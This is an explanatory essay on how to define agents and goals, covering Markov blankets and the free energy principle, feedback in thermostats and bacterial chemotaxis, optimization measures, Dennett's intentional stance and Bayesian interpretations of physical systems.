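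In the receptor example, the correct belief when the receptors are bound is that there is an 89 per cent chance of high sugar. If the cell's internal state represents even odds instead, the free energy is 1.26 (using natural logarithms), of which 0.80 is surprise and 0.46 is error. Correcting the belief reduces the free energy to 0.80. To reduce it further, the cell has to act to bring its receptors into a less surprising state. In Levine's example, an animal aims to keep its body at 37 °C, so a chill counts as surprising, and the animal dresses more warmly to remove it. A well-known objection is that a creature avoiding surprise should sit in a dark, quiet room. The usual answers are to specify which observations the creature wants, such as a body temperature of 37 °C, and to give it a separate reason to seek information.

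Researchers can build an agent that minimises free energy by design. Friston makes the bolder claim that the dynamics of any persisting thing already contain such an agent.

### Gaps in the derivation

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, showed that the literature used two non-equivalent definitions of a blanket. One, as in step 1, concerns which variables directly influence which. The other requires the inside and outside to be statistically independent given the blanket. They constructed a system of four variables, one of each type, in which the inside and outside never influence each other directly but remain dependent given the blanket. They also found a system with the reverse combination. In the first system, the dependence remains because the blanket's earlier state affected both the inside and the outside, and knowing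 only its present state does not remove the resulting correlation.

They also found a gap in Friston's original argument that the internal states arrive at the right belief. He reasoned that the divergence between the two beliefs must be zero because moving the internal and active states does not change it. But a quantity can be unaffected by those states without being zero, and Biehl and his co-authors gave an example where the divergence can be as large as one likes. Newer versions of the theory avoid this problem by attaching the belief to the most likely internal state for a given blanket state, as in step 5, instead of the actual internal state. But the most likely internal state depends only on the blanket, so it is no longer clear that the belief belongs to the inside.

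Friston and colleagues replied that some of the observations were correct but none undermined the principle. They said that it applies only to systems that satisfy both definitions at once, and that early papers had not made this explicit. The reply is fair, but it narrows a claim about everything that persists to a claim about systems with a particular structure, so the principle's reach depends on how common those systems are.

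In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) checked the simplest candidates, noisy linear systems whose parts influence one another weakly. The blanket formula holds to a first approximation, but when the next approximation adds the combined effect of two links, the inside and outside become dependent again except in special arrangements, such as influence running one way round a circle. The condition on circulating motion in step 4 is even harder to meet because it requires the agent and its environment to influence each other symmetrically, which living things and their surroundings do not do.

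Their most damaging result is that the average motion the principle describes can differ from the path a system actually takes. The principle averages over all the occasions when the system's blanket is in a given state, regardless of how the system got there. In one of their examples, a system with two variables spirals in towards a point while the averaged motion leads away from it. In weakly coupled systems, the averaged motion matches the movement of the most likely external state only if there is no noise and the agent observes its environment without affecting it. The agents one might want to explain do affect their environments, so they don't meet these conditions.

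Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, accepted that the derivations were largely correct but denied that they were fatal. He conjectured that a version based on whole paths through time instead of momentary states would work for a broad range of systems. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) uses the path-based version, which does not assume a steady state. It also allows blankets to move, because flames and organisms had seemed to be counterexamples.

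Another reply is that blankets are common after all. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) cites work in which the probability of finding a blanket approaches 1 as a system gains variables. These are "soft" blankets, though, which may leave a slight statistical dependence between the inside and outside of the system. If nearly every large system has one, finding one is weak evidence that the system is an agent.

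### Blankets around nothing

A simulation in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (Pearson, 2026) illustrates the problem. Two chemicals react and diffuse across a surface, forming spots that grow, divide, compete for one of the chemicals and die. The spots look a lot like simple organisms, although the equations describe only chemistry.

Pearson compared the concentration in the core of each spot with that in a ring just outside it, across about 96,000 snapshots of spots. He first took the blanket to be the flow of chemicals across the spot's edge. Taking account of this flow made the inside and outside 73 per cent more dependent, because the flow depends on the concentrations on both sides and is therefore a collider, like the burglar alarm. Using the concentration at the edge instead removed about a fifth of the dependence. A band of the surrounding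 chemicals about as thick as the spot's radius did work, screening off almost everything beyond it.

He then drew disks of the same size where there was no spot. A band screened those too, and it could be thinner. Thick blankets occur wherever influences travel only short distances, so they cannot be used to identify the spots.

Pearson also calculated a variational free energy for the spots. It rose before a spot divided and fell afterwards, as one might hope to see in a living thing. But a crude measure of how much a spot's shape differed from the average followed nearly the same curve, with a correlation of 0.93. Pearson looked at single moments in a system without noise, so his results do not refute the path-based theory. They do show that one can calculate a sensible free energy for something without any evidence that it infers anything.

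### A statistical tool or a physical surface

Bruineberg and his co-authors think the problem is more basic than the mathematics. They compare Pearl's blankets to the contour lines on a map, which help the reader but do not exist on the hillside. They argue that Friston's followers treat blankets as real features of the land, like rivers and mountains. They distinguish the two uses as "Pearl blankets" and "Friston blankets".

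They trace the shift to a simulation Friston published in 2013, in which particles in a "primordial soup" attract and repel one another at short range. He chose the eight most densely connected particles as the inside and used Pearl's method to find their blanket. The blanket particles surrounded the eight like a cell membrane. But the analysis counted only the electrochemical forces between particles, not the Newtonian ones, and a different threshold for counting a connection would have given a different network.

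Their own example is the knee-jerk reflex. The spinal neurons that make the leg kick can fire because the patient's brain sends a command or because a doctor's hammer hits the tendon. Suppose the brain's command is the inside. The firing of the spinal neurons is one of its effects, and the hammer is another cause of that firing, so the recipe puts the hammer in the patient's blanket. Adding the tendon and the sensory nerve, which this graph leaves out, moves the hammer outside, but then the patient's boundary depends on how much detail the modeller includes.

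The published responses disagreed. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) defended a continuum between treating blankets as useful tools and treating them as real boundaries. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) placed the blanket "in the eye of the beholder", arguing that a thinking creature has to represent its own boundary to work out what its actions cause. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) argued that Friston blankets do not achieve what their proponents want, even if one accepts them. Treating blankets as tools is the safest of these positions, but it means giving up on finding the agent in the dynamics, because someone has to choose the variables first.

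### When the matter keeps changing

A blanket surrounds a fixed set of variables, but some things move from one set to another. A clear example is the glider in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of square cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five "on" cells that reappears after four steps, shifted one cell diagonally. The cells themselves never move, but after twelve steps the glider has left every cell it started in, much as an organism replaces its atoms.

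Randall Beer, who studies artificial life, tried to define the glider's boundary in two 2014 papers, which Biehl describes as among the most complete attempts to formally define an agent. Beer started from the idea that a living thing is a closed network of processes that help sustain one another. Organisms build their own boundaries this way. In a glider, the processes are cells switching on, switching off or staying as they are, and the ones that belong to the network determine the boundary. Beer also studied how the glider responds to the cells around it, which gives it a simple form of perception. But he did not arrive at a general definition, because a pattern can lose its closure for a few steps or turn into a different pattern.

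Most other methods also have trouble with collisions, because they pick out the patterns present at each moment and then match them with the patterns at the next. If two gliders collide and one comes out, these methods don't determine whether it is either of the originals. Biehl notes that Friston's 2013 blankets have the same problem.

Biehl proposes to skip the matching and look for patterns that already extend through time. Such a pattern specifies the states of certain cells at certain steps. To test one, divide it into parts and calculate

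log [p(whole pattern) / (p(part 1) × p(part 2) × …)].

Biehl repeats this calculation for every possible way of dividing the pattern and calls the lowest result complete local integration. If this value is positive, each part makes the rest more probable, and the pattern counts as an entity.

For example, suppose that each half of a pattern appears in one history out of 100. If the halves were unrelated, both would appear in one out of 10,000. If they actually appear together in one out of 200, which is 50 times as often, this division scores about 5.6 bits. Dividing a glider from an unrelated pattern on the far side of the grid scores zero, so the two together are not an entity. Biehl relates the idea to the fact that partial organisms are much rarer than whole ones.

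This approach also departs from the standard model of an agent, where the same variables belong to the agent in every possible run. A glider passes through different cells and exists in some histories of the grid but not in others, so no fixed set of variables can represent it. The approach requires a lot of computation. The "on" cells of a glider over four steps make up 20 pieces, which can be divided into groups in about 52 trillion ways. Biehl worked out his examples for systems with just two variables, so it is still unknown whether his measure would pick out a bacterium.

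### Rocks have boundaries too

Biehl points out that soap bubbles pass his test without being agents. A rock presumably passes too, since the presence of one half makes the presence of the other more likely. A rock also has a good Markov blanket, because heat and pressure reach its centre only through its outer layers. His thesis then defines action and perception for any entity, but not goals.

A boundary identifies a system's inputs and outputs, which one needs to know before asking how the system responds to anything. A system can have more than one possible boundary. One can draw a thermostat's boundary around the control unit, with the temperature reading as input and the switch signal as output, or include the heater and count the heat as output. The boundary also does not show how the system works inside. A lookup table and a planner in identical robot bodies would have the same sensors,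 motors and boundary.

It also doesn't distinguish things that steer from things that don't. If someone moves a bacterium down the sugar slope, it tends to swim back up, while a rock moved to another part of a flat field stays there.

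## Feedback and steering towards a target

A bacterium, unlike a rock, corrects for being moved. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow based a theory of purpose on this kind of correction. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces their paper to Wiener and Bigelow's work during the Second World War on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

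### Purpose as the correction of errors

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" considers only what goes into an object and what comes out, and ignores the object's structure. It calls behaviour active if the object itself supplies the energy for it, and passive if the energy comes straight from outside, as when someone throws a stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if one can interpret it as directed at some final condition. A torpedo that homes in on a ship meets this definition. A clock does not, because although someone designed it for a purpose, its hands are not moving towards any final position.

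They admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague, and used feedback to make the idea more precise. In negative feedback, the gap between an object's present state and its goal controls what the object does next, so as to reduce the gap. This let them talk about purpose without supposing that a goal acts backwards in time. The torpedo turns because of where the ship is now, not because it will later hit the ship.

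Some behaviour that they counted as purposeful fits this account badly. A snake strikes at a frog too fast to adjust its aim using what it sees during the strike. They classed the strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback, but they also wrote that all purposeful behaviour needs signals from the goal at some time. The snake at least gets its signals before it moves. Okasha's *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022) raises a harder case, a salmon swimming to a home stream that has dried up and so can't send any signals.

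The philosopher Ernest Nagel described goal-directed behaviour as persistent and plastic. It is persistent because the system adjusts to disturbances that would otherwise keep it from the goal, and plastic because the system can reach the goal from different starting points or by different routes. His example was the water content of human blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. As Bedau explains in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, if someone drinks a lot of water, the kidneys remove more water from the blood and the muscles release less into it.

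### The same equation in a thermostat and a bowl

Both marks show up in a simplified thermostat that can heat or cool a room and closes half the gap to 20 °C every minute:

next temperature = T + 0.5(20 − T).

From 12 °C, the room goes to 16, 18 and then 19. Suppose someone then briefly opens a window and the temperature drops to 15. The next readings are 17.5, 18.75 and about 19.4. The rule contains nothing about windows, but it still corrects for the drop, and it would have worked from any starting temperature.

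If the correction is too large, the temperature overshoots by more each time. With 2.5 in place of 0.5, the room goes from 12 °C to 32, then to 2, then to 47. Rosenblueth and his co-authors compared this overshooting to a symptom of damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. When a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback.

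Now fill a bowl with thick syrup, put a ball in it, and lay a ruler across the top so that the lowest point of the bowl is at the 20 cm mark. Let *x* be the ball's distance from that point. Near the bottom, the force pulling the ball back is proportional to this distance, so we can write it as −*kx*. The drag of the syrup is proportional to the ball's speed, with some constant γ. In syrup this thick, the ball has almost no momentum and the two forces balance:

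γ dx/dt = −kx, so x(t) = x(0) e^(−kt/γ).

The distance therefore halves every 0.69 γ/*k* seconds. If someone reads the ruler at that interval, each position *P* is followed by *P* + 0.5(20 − *P*), the thermostat's rule with centimetres in place of degrees. For a ball released at 12 cm, the next readings are 16, 18 and 19 cm. If someone then pushes it back to 15 cm, the next readings are 17.5 and 18.75 cm.

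The two systems even fall short in the same way. A constant draught that cools the room by one degree a minute leaves it at 18 °C, because at that temperature the thermostat adds heat as fast as the draught removes it. A steady current of the right strength in the syrup holds the ball at 18 cm. Someone with only the two lists of numbers could not tell which came from the thermostat, so if the thermostat has a goal and the ball doesn't, the difference lies in something not recorded in those lists.

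### How a bacterium climbs a gradient

A thermostat has a dial that sets a target temperature and a sensor that shows how far the room is from it. *E. coli* has no set target for its position in the water and no sensor that shows its distance from one. It is also too small to compare the chemical concentrations at its two ends as it swims, so, according to *Rhizobial Chemotaxis and Motility Systems at Work in the Soil*, it compares concentrations over time.

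When the cell swims into slightly sweeter water, CheA becomes less active, less CheY carries a phosphate, and the run continues. CheW links the receptors to CheA. CheZ keeps removing phosphates from CheY, so the signal to tumble fades once CheA stops renewing it. According to *Quantitative Modeling of Escherichia coli Chemotactic Motion in Environments Varying in Space*, CheY reaches the motor by diffusion and binds there to the protein FliM.

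The methyl groups that gradually return CheA to its usual activity also provide the memory. They change more slowly than signals travel to the motors, so for a while after a rise in sugar they still match the earlier, weaker concentration. The mismatch between binding and methylation in effect compares the present with the recent past. *An Agent-Based Model of Signal Transduction in Bacterial Chemotaxis* reports that a change of about one part in a thousand in the share of occupied receptors is enough for a response.

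The target of this feedback loop is CheA's usual rate of activity, not sugar. The cell restores that rate much as a thermostat restores a temperature, and it moves towards sugar only because this takes time. If methylation were instantaneous, a rise in sugar would not affect tumbling.

Measurements of how long runs and tumbles last differ between studies. In *Characterization and Control of the Run-and-Tumble Dynamics of Escherichia Coli*, Kurzthaler, Zhao and colleagues (2022) averaged over at least ten thousand bacteria and found that runs lasted 2.39 seconds and tumbles 0.38 seconds, and that the cells swam at 16 micrometres a second. The classic figures, from 35 bacteria tracked in 1972, were 0.86 and 0.14 seconds. *High-throughput 3D tracking of bacteria on a standard phase contrast microscope* (2015) tracked 2,551 bacteria and found 0.64 and 0.19 seconds. It also found that a tumble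 turned the cell by 57 degrees on average. Random turns would average 90 degrees, so cells partly keep their old heading.

Suppose that every run goes either straight up the sugar gradient or straight down it, with equal odds. Downward runs last 2.4 seconds, and upward runs last 3 seconds (an invented figure) because the cell tumbles less when sugar is rising. One run each way, with two tumbles, takes about 6.2 seconds and leaves the cell about 10 micrometres further up the gradient. In ten minutes it climbs nearly a millimetre. Real runs point in all directions, which slows the climb.

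The cell also wanders at random. Based on how cells spread without a gradient, as measured by Kurzthaler and her co-authors, a cell typically wanders about half a millimetre along any given line in ten minutes. This distance grows with the square root of time, while the distance climbed grows in proportion to time, so after an hour the cell in the example has climbed more than 5 millimetres and wandered only about 1.

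The same team also showed how much depends on one protein, CheZ. They deleted its gene and added a copy that they could switch on with a chemical. Without the chemical, the cells tumbled continually. With more of it, the cells swam at about the same speed but travelled up to a hundred times further between tumbles. A cell stuck at either extreme can still turn its motors, but it can't steer, because steering depends on varying how often it tumbles.

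No molecule in this circuit represents a grain of sugar or the place where sugar is most concentrated. The receptors respond to binding, CheY to phosphates and the motors to CheY. The methyl groups reflect past concentrations, but not a future the cell is trying to reach. Steering towards sugar appears only in the average of many runs. Why bacteria have this circuit is a question about evolution.

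### Optimizing systems

The bacterium, the thermostat and the ball all fit a definition that Alex Flint (2020) proposed in *The ground of optimization*. An optimizing system tends to move from any state in a large set, called the basin of attraction, into a much smaller target set, even when disturbed along the way. Flint applies this to a whole closed system, including both whatever steers and whatever is steered, so the definition can be used without first drawing a boundary around an agent.

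One of his examples is a program that computes the square root of two. It starts from a guess *x* and repeatedly replaces it with

x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2),

which moves the guess downhill on the curve (*x*² − 2)². If someone overwrites the guess with 5 while the program is running, it takes longer but still arrives at 1.414. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. Flint describes the basin as every number the computer can store, which is too generous. Starting from −1, the program finds the negative root. At 0 the curve is flat, so the program stops there. A guess of 100 jumps to about −3,900 and then shoots off towards infinity.

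Another example is a team of builders sealed in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. If someone sneaks in at night and removes a wall, the builders replace it the next day, so the chamber as a whole moves towards containing a finished house. By contrast, if someone nudges a moving ball on a billiard table, the balls come to rest in a different arrangement, and a satellite knocked out of its orbit does not go back. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't steer the water towards a target either, because the water starts in the target set and a drop that gets out doesn't return.

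Flint then grades optimizing systems in three ways:

- **Robustness** is how many kinds of disturbance the system can withstand, and how large they can be. A ball in a valley stops at a barrier. If there is also a robot that wants the ball at the bottom, it can lift the ball over.
- **Duality** is how clearly the system divides into a part that steers and a part that it steers. The robot and the ball divide easily. A tree grows towards its full size, and can grow back after someone cuts it off at the base, but no part of it does the steering while the rest gets steered.
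- **Retargetability** is whether a tiny change can give the system a different target. Changing a few memory cells could make the robot take the ball to the top of the valley. No comparably small change would make a ball on its own roll somewhere else.

A thermostat is easy to retarget by turning its dial, but it is less robust because it can't compensate for a broken heater. A lookup table and a planner that take the same actions steer equally well, so they can't be distinguished by behaviour alone.

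The clause about disturbances adds nothing when a disturbance only moves the system to another point in the basin, since the definition already covers every starting point there. The clause matters when a disturbance changes something else, such as the barrier in the valley. How robust a system looks therefore depends on which changes the modeller thinks to include. The definition also does not specify how small the target set must be.

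### Measuring the size of the target

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, had already suggested a way to measure this in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It needs a ranking of the possible outcomes from best to worst, and a probability for each outcome in the absence of any optimisation. One adds up the probabilities of all the outcomes at least as good as the actual one and calls the total *p*. The optimisation is then

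log₂(1/p) bits.

The bacterium's dish can be divided into 1,024 equal squares, ranked by how much sugar they contain. An unsteered cell is equally likely to end up in any of them. A cell that reaches the best square scores 10 bits, because *p* is 1/1,024 and 1,024 is 2¹⁰. The 32nd-best square scores 5 bits and the worst scores 0, since each additional bit corresponds to a target half the size.

A ball that settles in the lowest of 1,024 squares in a bowl also scores 10 bits if all the squares were equally likely. If the baseline is instead what gravity would have done, the ball was certain to end up there and scores nothing. A later review, *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, makes the choice of baseline explicit by including a default distribution, which describes what to expect if nobody acts or if someone takes a standard action. For the bacterium, a natural default is a cell that swims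 but can't sense. For the thermostat, it is a room with the heater unplugged. The ball has no steering part to remove, so a comparable default would require switching off gravity.

Yudkowsky excludes trivial cases by arguing that talk of optimisation becomes useful when we can predict where something will end up but not the steps by which it will get there. If a coin always lands heads, it is simpler to say so than to say that the coin wants to land heads. The ball in the syrup is also excluded, because we can predict its steps. He accepts that this test depends on the observer, since a sufficiently powerful mind could predict a human being step by step.

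Another reader compared a climber that reaches the top of a single hill with one that finds the highest of many hills. Both climbers get the same score if their summits are equally rare among the available points, although the second seems more capable. Yudkowsky replied that he was measuring the target, not the effort of finding it. A different reader pointed out that a high score need not be evidence of an optimiser. If any optimiser in the area would have reached 100 bits, an outcome worth 10 bits is evidence that none was at work.

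### Trying options and steering a single course

Abram Demski argues in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that Yudkowsky's measure conflates two kinds of optimisation. In selection, a process can try out many options, get feedback on each, and keep the best, so only the final choice matters. In control, a system has one course of events to steer, and every move affects what it can do next. His example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which flies only one path. *Control vs Selection*, a later essay, gives a corresponding example of selection, a device that can teleport you to any point in space and back until you find the target.

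The difference affects what the bits mean. A selection process has a list of options and a way of scoring them, so an observer can compare its choice with a random one. A controller's alternatives are paths it never took, and the observer has to decide what would have happened on them. The goal may not be written down in the controller, so the observer may have to infer that too.

The bacterium resembles a selector in that it tries a heading, keeps it for longer if the sugar rises, and otherwise picks another. But each trial moves the cell, so it loses time and distance on a bad one. Demski classes a similar problem as control, in which a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown odds learns from every pull but also wins or loses money on it. Flint's square-root program, by contrast, loses nothing by making bad guesses before it reaches a good one.

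Selection and control can also contain each other. A chess program is a controller, since it plays one game and can't take back its moves, but it chooses each move by searching through many possible continuations. Similarly, the planner selects inside its model and controls in the world. Its choice can be compared with the other options it considered, but how well that choice works in the world depends on how accurate the model is. A lookup table can control without selecting, although an earlier search may have filled in its rows.

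Demski arranges examples in a series from bottle caps through thermostats, plants and guided missiles to chess programs. He thinks things become agent-like somewhere before the chess program, but doesn't say where. He also suspects that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system. This seems right for the chess program, which one can usefully analyse both ways, but is less convincing for a simple thermostat, which has no list of options to search.

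### Keeping out the ball and the river

Flint calls the ball a weak optimizing system. Nagel would not call it goal-directed, because then everything that settles into equilibrium would be, and the term would apply to almost every process and no longer distinguish anything. Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem. A marble in a bowl is plastic, because it reaches the bottom from any side, and persistent, because it returns there after a push. A river likewise reaches the sea from many sources. Several extra requirements might exclude such cases.

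One requirement is that the system should have its own supply of energy, as in the 1943 paper's definition of active behaviour. A heater burns fuel, and the bacterium's motors run on a flow of protons across its membrane. The ball and the river only use up energy that something else gave them by lifting them. This also explains why the badly adjusted thermostat can make the temperature swing ever further from 20 °C, while a ball in a bowl can't swing ever higher unless something pushes it.

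Requiring an internal source of energy excludes the ball and the river and keeps the thermostat and the bacterium, but it gives the wrong result in other cases. Rosenblueth and his co-authors counted a soaring bird as passive because the energy for its flight comes from outside it, yet the bird may well be searching for food. Bedau invented the example of a pendulum with a steel bob above a battery-powered electromagnet, which has an energy supply but doesn't seem to have a goal. Some early cyberneticists thought energy was irrelevant. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions* calls it immaterial because information is what goes round the circuit.

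A stricter version of plasticity would require the system to find another way when something blocks its path. The ball fails because it stops at a barrier. The bacterium passes because it tumbles and tries a new direction. A dammed river also passes, since it rises until it spills over the lowest point, but the thermostat fails because it has no other way to heat the room if someone cuts off its fuel. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama also want goal-directed behaviour to end in a meaningful way, for example by registering success or giving up. A river would probably fail that test, because nothing in it registers that the water has reached the sea.

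Nagel's own solution was to require independent variables. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that spread as a steam engine speeds up and reduce its supply of steam. If someone disconnects the governor, the arms can have any spread at any engine speed. No law of nature links the spread to the speed, so the link must come from how the machine is built. With the ball, the force pulling it back follows directly from its position.

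Bedau considers six conditions along these lines and rejects them all. Some exclude systems that clearly have goals, such as the one that regulates water in the blood, and three would count pendulums as goal-directed. A pendulum meets the condition that a system have two independent variables if its bob hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature. Putting a magnet under a steel bob gives it two independent restoring forces. If the causes must be indirect, one can build a contraption in which the length of the rubber band depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge.

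These examples show that complexity doesn't create a goal. However, none of his pendulums has one part that measures how far the bob has swung and another that acts on the measurement. Requiring separate sensing and acting parts would exclude the pendulums, the ball and the river, but keep the governor, the thermostat and the bacterium, whose receptors and motors are different proteins with a relay between them.

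Bedau also objects that a bowl, too, is put together in a particular way. If someone shatters it, the marble stops returning to the bottom, just as the engine's speed stops being steady without its governor. The cases differ when someone reconnects the parts instead of breaking them. When Levine's thermostat is wired to an air conditioner, every part still works, but the correction is reversed and the temperature falls from 12 °C to 8, then 2, then −7. The bacterium has a similar reversal built in. Repellents make CheA more active, whereas attractants make it less active, and the same relay and motors then carry the cell away from the source, as *Chemotaxis in Escherichia coli* describes. The bowl has no link between the marble's position and the force on it that one could reverse while leaving the rest intact.

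Rewiring is a better test than retargetability alone. An iron ball on a table will roll to a new place if someone moves a magnet underneath, so its target is easy to change. But the magnet doesn't respond to where the ball is, so there is no feedback connection to reverse. The test works less well on Flint's tree, which steers its growth without any obvious division into sensors, links and motors. The test also requires access to the mechanism, which "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) deliberately ignored.

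Bedau gives up on identifying goals by a system's causes and effects. He thinks the marble lacks a goal because its behaviour does nobody any good. If an animal used an organ like a marble in a bowl to keep its balance, the marble would move exactly as before, but its movements would serve a purpose. This account excludes the ball and the river as long as nothing benefits from them, and it counts the thermostat as goal-directed because people like warm rooms. It is less clear how it applies to a thermostat that keeps heating an abandoned house.

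## Whether a goal belongs to the system or to its observer

On Bedau's account, a thermostat's goal depends on whether its behaviour benefits anyone. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test that leaves benefit out: a thermostat has a goal if treating it as having one is a good way to predict what it does. The test is easy to apply, but it seems to put the goal in the mind of whoever makes the prediction.

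### The intentional stance

Dennett compared three strategies for predicting a system. The physical stance uses the laws of physics and the system's physical make-up. The design stance assumes that the system works as its designer intended, which is how most people predict that an alarm clock will ring. The intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, then predicts that it will act rationally on those beliefs and wants. Dennett held that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts really does have beliefs and goals, and that having them involves nothing more.

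"True Believers" (1981) describes a prediction contest between an Earthling and a Martian who can calculate the movement of every particle. They hear a woman on the telephone tell her husband to pick up some wine if he is bringing his boss home for dinner. The Earthling predicts that within an hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian can reach the same prediction, but only after an enormous calculation. He also misses that the husband could have taken another road or bought the wine at another shop, with quite different particle movements, and still have arrived with the bottle.

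Critics replied that if goals are only aids to prediction, they may be useful fictions. Dennett answered in "Real Patterns" (1991) with pictures of black and white bars in which some of the dots have the wrong colour. Listing the colour of every dot in a 900-dot picture takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, one can describe the bars briefly and list the exceptions at about 10 bits each, for a total not much over 90 bits. If a random half of the dots are wrong, mentioning the bars saves nothing. Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if a description shorter than the full list exists, whether or not anyone has found that description.

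On this view, "it swims towards sugar" names a real pattern in the paths of a bacterium, because it replaces a very long list of positions, though with some errors. Two observers may still differ over whether to use a simple pattern with many exceptions or a complicated one with few. Dennett thought both observers could predict successfully and that there need be no further fact about which of them was right.

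### The odds that something is an agent

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between stances into a calculation. An observer records a system's inputs and outputs and considers two kinds of explanation. A device follows a rule that links inputs directly to outputs. An agent has a goal and usually takes the best action for reaching it. Let *D* be the probability of the recorded behaviour averaged over all the devices the observer considers, and *A* the same average over all the agents. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes's rule gives

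P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D).

For example, if the behaviour has a probability of 0.02 on the agent hypothesis and 0.001 on the device hypothesis, an observer who first thought the two hypotheses equally likely would now put the probability that the system is an agent at 0.02/0.021, or about 95 per cent. An observer who first thought that only one system in a hundred was an agent would put it at about 17 per cent.

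Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device hypothesis, the triangle chose each move from its last move and whatever was in front of it, which allows about 280 trillion different rules. Under the agent hypothesis, its goal was to reach one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device hypothesis was favoured by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent hypothesis was favoured by about 940 to one. The agent hypothesis was also favoured, by about 100,000 to one, when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a distant balloon that it could have reached in 36, so a system can pass as an agent even if it pursues its goal quite inefficiently.

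The verdict also depends on which possibilities the observer considers. In one run the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. An observer who assumed that goals never change would have called it a device, while one who allowed for occasional changes of goal would have been almost certain it was an agent. In another run the triangle followed the walls, and the observer strongly favoured the device hypothesis. But all the candidate goals were balloons, so the observer never considered that the triangle's goal might be to stay near a wall.

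Considering every possible device doesn't remove the problem. If the devices include all computer programs, some of them contain a planner and a goal, so any agent is also a device. Its description as a device is longer than its description as an agent by at most the length of the planning program. The evidence that something is an agent therefore has a fixed limit, however long one watches. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run. But this penalty doesn't apply to the planning that agents do, so everything may start to look like an agent, and they suggest an extra penalty on goals too. Both penalties are reasonable, but someone has to choose their size.

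According to Orseau and colleagues, the thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. One of the neural networks in the Go-playing program AlphaGo plays well without looking ahead, yet it counts as an agent, because a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is only four words. By the same reasoning, a lookup table is an agent if it plays well enough, since the test is based only on behaviour.

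### Reading beliefs from physical states

Wentworth's complaint about biology was that nobody knows which equations to solve to get from a cell's chemistry to its beliefs. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, offer some. They start with a machine, meaning a set of internal states and a rule for how each input changes them. An interpretation map assigns a belief to every internal state, in the form of probabilities for different hypotheses about the outside world. It comes with a model, which gives the probability of each input under each hypothesis. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever input *s* moves the machine from state *y* to state *y′*,

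belief in h at y × p(s | h) = p(s according to y) × belief in h at y′.

This is Bayes's rule, with physical states standing in for the beliefs before and after the evidence. (The full theory also covers hypotheses about a world that changes.)

One example is a counter that goes up by one when it receives a plus and down by one when it receives a minus. Suppose there are two hypotheses: 75 per cent of the inputs are pluses, or only 25 per cent are. When the counter stands at *k*, Bayes's rule gives odds of 3ᵏ to 1 in favour of "mostly pluses", so the belief in that hypothesis is 50 per cent at zero, 75 per cent at one and 90 per cent at two. A minus then takes the counter back to one and the belief back to 75 per cent, which is the correct belief after two pluses and a minus.

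The same counter has other consistent interpretations. If the hypotheses are 60 and 40 per cent, a reading of two represents a belief of about 69 per cent, the same figure the imagined bacterium in the POMDP reached after two rises in sugar. We cannot determine which interpretation is right from the counter's inner workings. Virgo and colleagues leave open the possibility that we could do so from wider facts, such as what its designer intended or what evolution selected it for.

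Although an observer chooses among a system's many interpretations, they still tell us something about the system, because which ones are available depends on how it works. We can in principle find that out by experiment. Every machine has a trivial interpretation, in which all its states carry the same belief and no input changes it. Interpretations in which beliefs change are harder to find. Virgo and colleagues prove that a machine with finitely many states has no such interpretation if every input could move it from any state to any other. Bayes's rule determines the belief at the new state, so if the machine might land in any state, every state must carry the same belief.

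This is a good reply, but it leaves the test both too strict and too lenient. It is too strict because molecules in a cell move at random, so over a long enough step almost any change of state has some tiny probability. Taken literally, the theorem would then imply that a bacterium has no beliefs that respond to evidence. Virgo and colleagues expect that similar conditions exist for approximate reasoning, which is what a cell would need. The test is too lenient because it admits a tape recorder that keeps everything it records. One can assign to each length of tape whatever a perfect reasoner would conclude from the recording, and the assignment will be consistent for any model, even though the recorder only stores the evidence for these beliefs and never uses it.

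### Goals that come too easily

A belief that guides action is harder to attribute. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, set two conditions for calling a machine with inputs and outputs an agent. Its states must have a consistent interpretation as beliefs about the hidden state of some POMDP, allowing for the effects of its actions. In every state, its output must also be the best action given the corresponding belief.

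One example is a machine based on a decision problem that Edward Sondik solved in 1978. The machine stores a number between 0 and 1, and takes action 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. From 0.5, one input moves the number to 0.648 and the other moves it to 0.12. The rules for these moves are a few fractions, but if the number is read as the probability that a hidden world is in the first of two states, they are exactly Bayes's rule for Sondik's problem, and the threshold is the best policy. The machine never receives a reward. The reward and the hidden world exist only in the interpretation, and the machine's real surroundings may be nothing like them.

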